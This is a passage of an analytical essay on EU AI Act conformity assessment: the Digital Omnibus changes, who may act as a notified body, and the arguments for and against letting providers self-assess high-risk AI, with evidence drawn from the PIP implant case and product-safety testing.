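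The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act to remove overlaps with the Machinery Regulation. Article 43(3) and most of the Act's other provisions therefore no longer apply to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, the duty to have a quality management system, and the rules on logs, monitoring and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those published under the AI Act.

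The level of protection is meant to stay consistent with the AI Act, but the assessment could differ. The Omnibus orders changes to the requirements for machinery, but not to the procedures for checking them. The maker of a robot arm that learns to avoid workers can choose Module B followed by C, Module G or Module H. Under B and C, a notified body would examine the design, but no rule in the Omnibus would require the audit of the maker's quality management system that Article 43(3) requires for a toy or a lift.

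Medical devices remain in Section A for now, but a reform of the medical device rules is pending. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, criticises the position of the European Parliament's health committee and warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, so they have a commercial interest in keeping them. If medical devices moved to Section B as machinery did, Article 43(3) would no longer apply to them directly.

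### Who may carry out the assessments

The Omnibus also made the AI Office, a part of the Commission, responsible for pre-launch third-party assessments of the high-risk AI systems it supervises (Article 75(1e)). These include many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The first category excludes AI in Annex I products, so the new role will mainly concern biometrics, such as a tool that a company builds on its own language model to detect anger in customers' voices.

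The provider of such a tool applies to the Commission, which must entrust the assessment to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the work is inadequate. The provider therefore has less control over who assesses the tool, although it still pays the notified body directly.

When a national authority notifies a body under the Act, it uses codes to define what the body may assess. One set of codes covers the product law, another the type of biometric system, and a third the technology, with separate entries for image processing, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body that wanted to assess the ride-on car would need the code for toys and probably the one for images and video. One designation under the Act can cover several product laws, and a body can submit a single application for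 the Act and a product law if that product law provides for it.

The European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, recommends accrediting Annex VII assessors on the basis of EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for bodies that certify products. For Module H, it often recommends a standard for auditors of management systems, with additional requirements on product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues consider both standards suitable for AI, so they criticise the choice of procedures more than the competence rules for notified bodies.

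Notified bodies that already work under a Section A law can assess the AI in products covered by that law without a new designation if their existing notification included a check of certain requirements in Article 31. These requirements concern independence from providers, professional competence, and staff with knowledge of the relevant AI. These notified bodies must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

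What happens after that date is less clear. Recital 18 describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for notified bodies to apply but no end date for the power. A notified body that applies on time but is still waiting in August 2028 could therefore argue that it may continue, since a recital cannot override an article.

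The arrangement does not help biometric providers, because it covers only AI in Section A products. These providers need a body designated under the Act itself, except for systems where a public authority acts as the notified body. The provisions on designation have applied since August 2025, but it is unclear how many bodies member states have designated. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), Germany's upper house cleared the national implementing law only in July 2026, and TÜV-Verband then called for procedures for notifying assessment bodies to be developed quickly.

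## The dispute over self-assessment

In recital 125 of the AI Act, legislators accept that the complexity and risks of high-risk systems call for a procedure with notified bodies. Among stand-alone systems, however, they limit this procedure to biometrics, "at least in an initial phase", and rely on internal control for the rest. Data protection authorities and several legal scholars think this leaves too much to providers, while other critics think the Act already demands too much of them. No provider has had to carry out internal control yet, so both sides argue from principle and from experience with other products.

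### Why legislators chose internal control

Recital 125 justifies self-assessment for stand-alone AI on the grounds that professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and that stand-alone AI carries different risks. In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission also argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, so internal checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards seemed a reasonable solution for the early years.

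The Commission's 2021 impact assessment compared a voluntary label, separate laws for each sector and several versions of a single AI law. The versions of the single law differed mainly in how much AI they covered. Under all of them, notified bodies would assess AI in products, while other systems would undergo internal checks. Critics soon asked for notified bodies to assess all high-risk AI, which none of the versions included.

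Cost was also part of the dispute. The proposal estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2 to 4% of the system's value. These were forecasts, since nobody had yet assessed a system under the Act. A firm that sells a cheap tool, or that replaces the underlying model twice a year and needs a new assessment each time, would pay more relative to the system's value.

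Much higher figures circulated for the quality management system. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, considered an average small or medium-sized firm with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. Drawing on the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he calculated that the system would reduce the firm's profits by 40%, which implies a cost of about €400,000. He was especially concerned about start-ups that have to build such a system from scratch. But this cost has little bearing on who should do the assessing, because Article 17 requires a quality management system under internal control too. A notified body's fee would be an additional cost.

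In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects to the Act more broadly, describing it as overregulation that asks too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes in the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. Like Voss, she objects to the amount of work the Act requires, and critics who share that objection are unlikely to want notified bodies added. A legislator could in principle, however, combine lighter requirements with an independent check.

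### Providers as judges of their own systems

A company that assesses its own hiring tool can start selling it if it finds the tool compliant, but otherwise has to delay the launch, retrain the model or give up the product. Even an honest company may miss problems, because the people who chose the data and the tests are likely to share the assumptions behind them. In 2024, Sandra Wachter, who studies law and technology at Oxford, counted self-certification and weak oversight among the Act's main flaws.

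Defenders of self-assessment answer that wrongly declaring a system compliant is expensive. Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. An authority can also take the system off the market.

How well the penalties deter firms depends on the chance of being caught. The maximum fine for a firm with a turnover of €10 million is €300,000. If the firm hypothetically put its chance of being caught at 1%, the expected fine would be €3,000, no more than the lowest estimate of the cost of verifying a single system. Losing a product or a reputation may hurt the firm more than the fine, but heavy penalties cannot make up for authorities rarely checking.

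The threat of a lawsuit puts limited pressure on providers, and it is weakest for systems that sort people, most of which go through internal control. The Commission planned separate liability rules for AI in 2021 but withdrew its proposal in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination as such. A rejected job applicant would have to rely on equality law, normally against the employer, and has no right under the AI Act to see the provider's tests.

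The best-known demand for outside assessment came in June 2021 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU institutions. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* called for third-party assessment as a general rule because the risks of AI "are yet to be fully understood". The two bodies acknowledged that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has no such rule even for high-risk uses of personal data. They also wanted the outside auditor to check compliance with data protection law before a system receives the CE marking.

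Legislators instead took much the same uncertainty as a reason to rely less on certifiers, since certifiers have no experience of new risks either. That inexperience is a good reason to doubt a certifier's judgement on difficult questions, but a weaker reason to do without one, because an auditor who knows no more about AI than the provider can still check whether the provider ran the tests it reports.

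### Value judgements and technical standards

A toy maker can check whether a small part is a choking hazard by seeing whether it fits in a test cylinder, but no comparable test settles whether a hiring tool is fair. Under EU equality law, a practice that puts women at a disadvantage may be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and courts decide this case by case. Under internal control, the provider makes the initial judgement on its own.

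Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argued in 2024 that a model taken from product safety is poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. Harmonised standards could narrow the provider's discretion, but someone then has to write the value judgements into them. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the real rule-making would happen in the standardisation bodies, private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. The EDPB and EDPS wanted data protection authorities to help draft the standards. They also called it a "blind spot" that the proposal did not mention the people affected by AI systems.

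However, a notified body would face the same difficulty. It would have to apply the same terms, such as "acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy, and it is usually a private company too. It might apply them more consistently, because it assesses many systems while a provider assesses only its own. But it has no better claim than the provider to decide how much inequality society should tolerate.

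Providers of lie detectors for police and border authorities assess their own systems through internal control. A provider can measure how often its device agrees with a benchmark, but whether the technology as a whole can reliably detect lies is a separate question. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to ban AI systems without proven scientific validity and gave polygraphs as an example. A better assessor would not resolve an objection to the use itself.

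Anyone assessing a system before launch also has limited information about how customers will use it. The EDPB and EDPS pointed out that a provider cannot always assess every use, so its risk assessment will be more general than one by the organisation using the system. They wanted users to carry out their own data protection impact assessment for the specific context. A notified body examining the system before launch would know just as little as the provider about the places where it will be used, such as a warehouse or an asylum office.

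### Checks that come after the harm

Under internal control, an applicant can lose out on a job because of a biased score before anyone outside the company has read the documentation. The 2021 impact assessment recognised that people may not notice when an AI system has violated their rights, and that those who do often struggle to prove it. An authority that waits for complaints may therefore hear nothing about a system that treats thousands of people badly.

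The same document warned that authorities might lack the resources to supervise AI and might find some systems hard to audit. In a summary of the assessment, the European Commission suggested that member states could build on their existing market surveillance, but only if they had enough technical expertise and staff. The EDPS said its new duties would require significantly more money and people.

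The European Commission has since reported, in its Omnibus proposal, that its consultations revealed delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies. These delays weaken the later checks on which internal control relies and hold up the notified bodies that could replace it.

Checks after launch do have advantages. An authority can study how a system behaves with real applicants, which nobody can do beforehand. It can also concentrate on the systems that cause concern, whereas notified bodies would spend much of their time on systems that turn out to be harmless. Registration in the EU database and the duty to report serious incidents also give authorities some leads they lack for most toys.

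These advantages matter only if the checks happen. Authorities inspect only a small share of ordinary products, and repeating the tests on a hiring tool takes far more expertise than inspecting most consumer goods. For products in general, the consumer group BEUC's *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026) lists more effective national market surveillance and enforcement at EU level among its six main requests.

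### Notified bodies and their paying clients

Outside assessment also involves a conflict of interest, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body, and a body known for strictness may lose customers. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

The rules on independence, accreditation and applying to only one body at a time reduce this conflict but do not remove it. The best-known failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between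 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and in that period never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010.

The Court held that, under the law then in force, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. EU medical device rules have since introduced unannounced audits.

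The PIP case shows how little an audit of procedures may reveal about the product. It is not evidence that self-assessment works better, since a company willing to deceive its auditors would also have signed a false declaration. An AI provider could similarly give the assessor a carefully cleaned dataset and train its commercial model on other data. Annex VII offers better protection than the procedure PIP went through, because the notified body examines the AI system as well as the company's procedures. But like that procedure, it has no express rule on unannounced visits, a gap that helped PIP hide its fraud for years.

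### Evidence from consumer goods

The testing industry has tried to measure how well self-declaration works. In 2022, the TIC Council, an international association of testing and certification companies, took 120 electrical products from shops in seven EU countries. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), the sample was random and included both well-known brands and unbranded goods. All the products had a CE marking, and none showed signs of an outside assessment. A laboratory with no ties to the association tested them against the safety clauses of harmonised standards, such as those on heating and insulation.

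Of the 120 products, 85 (71%) failed. The laboratory considered 28 (23% of the 120) dangerous enough to cause fires, serious injury or loss of property. Compared with the association's surveys from 2012 to 2017, failures had risen by 15% and dangerous failures by 6%. Intertek (2023), a testing company, concluded that the EU market was still full of non-compliant, self-assessed products.

These rates are high, even allowing for possible bias from a sponsor that would profit from mandatory testing and from testing companies' staff buying the samples. Some of the 85 failures may be less serious than they sound. The tests also covered warnings, and standards are voluntary, so a product can fail one and still be legal. The survey's main weakness is that the association did not test certified products in the same way, so the results cannot show how many of the failures an outside assessment would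 have prevented.

Health Canada, CPSC and PROFECO's *Consensus paper* reports similar results from joint tests of phone and laptop chargers by the product safety agencies of Canada, the United States and Mexico. Every uncertified USB charger failed several tests, including tests of electrical insulation and flammability. Chargers with only a CE marking did as badly as those with no marking. The agencies do not sell certification, but they chose uncertified models because these appeared more often in incident reports, and they give no results for a certified group of USB chargers. The chargers were sold in North America, where a CE marking has no legal force, so some may never have gone through any EU procedure.

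In their tests, Health Canada, CPSC and PROFECO also found hazards that existing standards did not adequately address, such as excessive voltage that can overheat a phone's battery, and proposed additional tests. A certifier that followed those standards could have approved a charger with that fault.

Toys would allow a more direct comparison, because US law requires independent laboratories to test children's toys while the EU lets many makers assess their own. Comparing recall counts would still be misleading, since an authority that inspects more toys will find more faults. The European Commission considered extending third-party assessment when it prepared its reform of the toy rules, but its 2023 proposal kept Module A.

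This evidence applies only partly to AI. Makers of chargers had detailed standards and simple tests, and many still sold unsafe products. Providers of hiring or credit software have vaguer requirements and, for now, almost no harmonised standards, so mistakes seem at least as likely. On the other hand, some unsafe chargers come from sellers who are hard to trace and may ignore the law. A company that sells software to banks or public authorities usually has a contract, a known address and customers who ask questions. Outsiders can also buy a charger and test it, whereas they may never get access to a credit-scoring system. High failure rates in consumer goods are therefore a reason to doubt self-assessment, but they do not predict how often AI providers will assess their systems incorrectly.

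### Proposed changes

The EDPB and EDPS proposal to make outside assessment the general rule would most directly address the provider's conflict of interest. Its weakness is that if the rule applied from December 2027 and few notified bodies were ready, safe systems would be delayed along with unsafe ones. Legislators could begin by requiring outside assessment in areas where people cannot avoid the system and a mistake may ruin a life, such as asylum and policing.

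Another proposal is prior approval by a public authority. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have argued for a licensing system in which high-risk AI is unlawful until its provider has justified it. Approval by an authority would remove the commercial relationship between assessor and client and leave value judgements to a body that answers to the public. The Act already has something similar, since market surveillance authorities act as the notified body for biometric systems intended for the police. Even the voluntary label in the 2021 impact assessment combined self-assessment with a prior check by national authorities. But licensing every high-risk system would require many more specialists, whom authorities already struggle to find.

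The Commission can make some changes without a new law. Under Article 43(5), it can update the procedures in Annexes VI and VII in light of technical progress, such as better methods for testing AI. Article 43(6) goes further and lets it extend all or part of Annex VII to the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. For example, it could have notified bodies examine the documentation of credit-scoring systems without also auditing each provider's quality management system.

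The Commission must first consider evidence on how well internal control works. That evidence cannot exist until providers have used the procedure, so it is unlikely to be available before 2028. Complaints alone would give a distorted picture. Authorities could get a more accurate one by repeating the providers' tests on a random sample of registered systems.

The Commission must also consider the capacity of notified bodies. Testing companies have little reason to hire specialists in credit scoring or recruitment software while they have no such systems to assess under the law, and the Commission may hesitate to extend Annex VII until they do hire them. The Commission could give them a reason to hire by announcing well in advance which uses it intends to move to outside assessment, and when.
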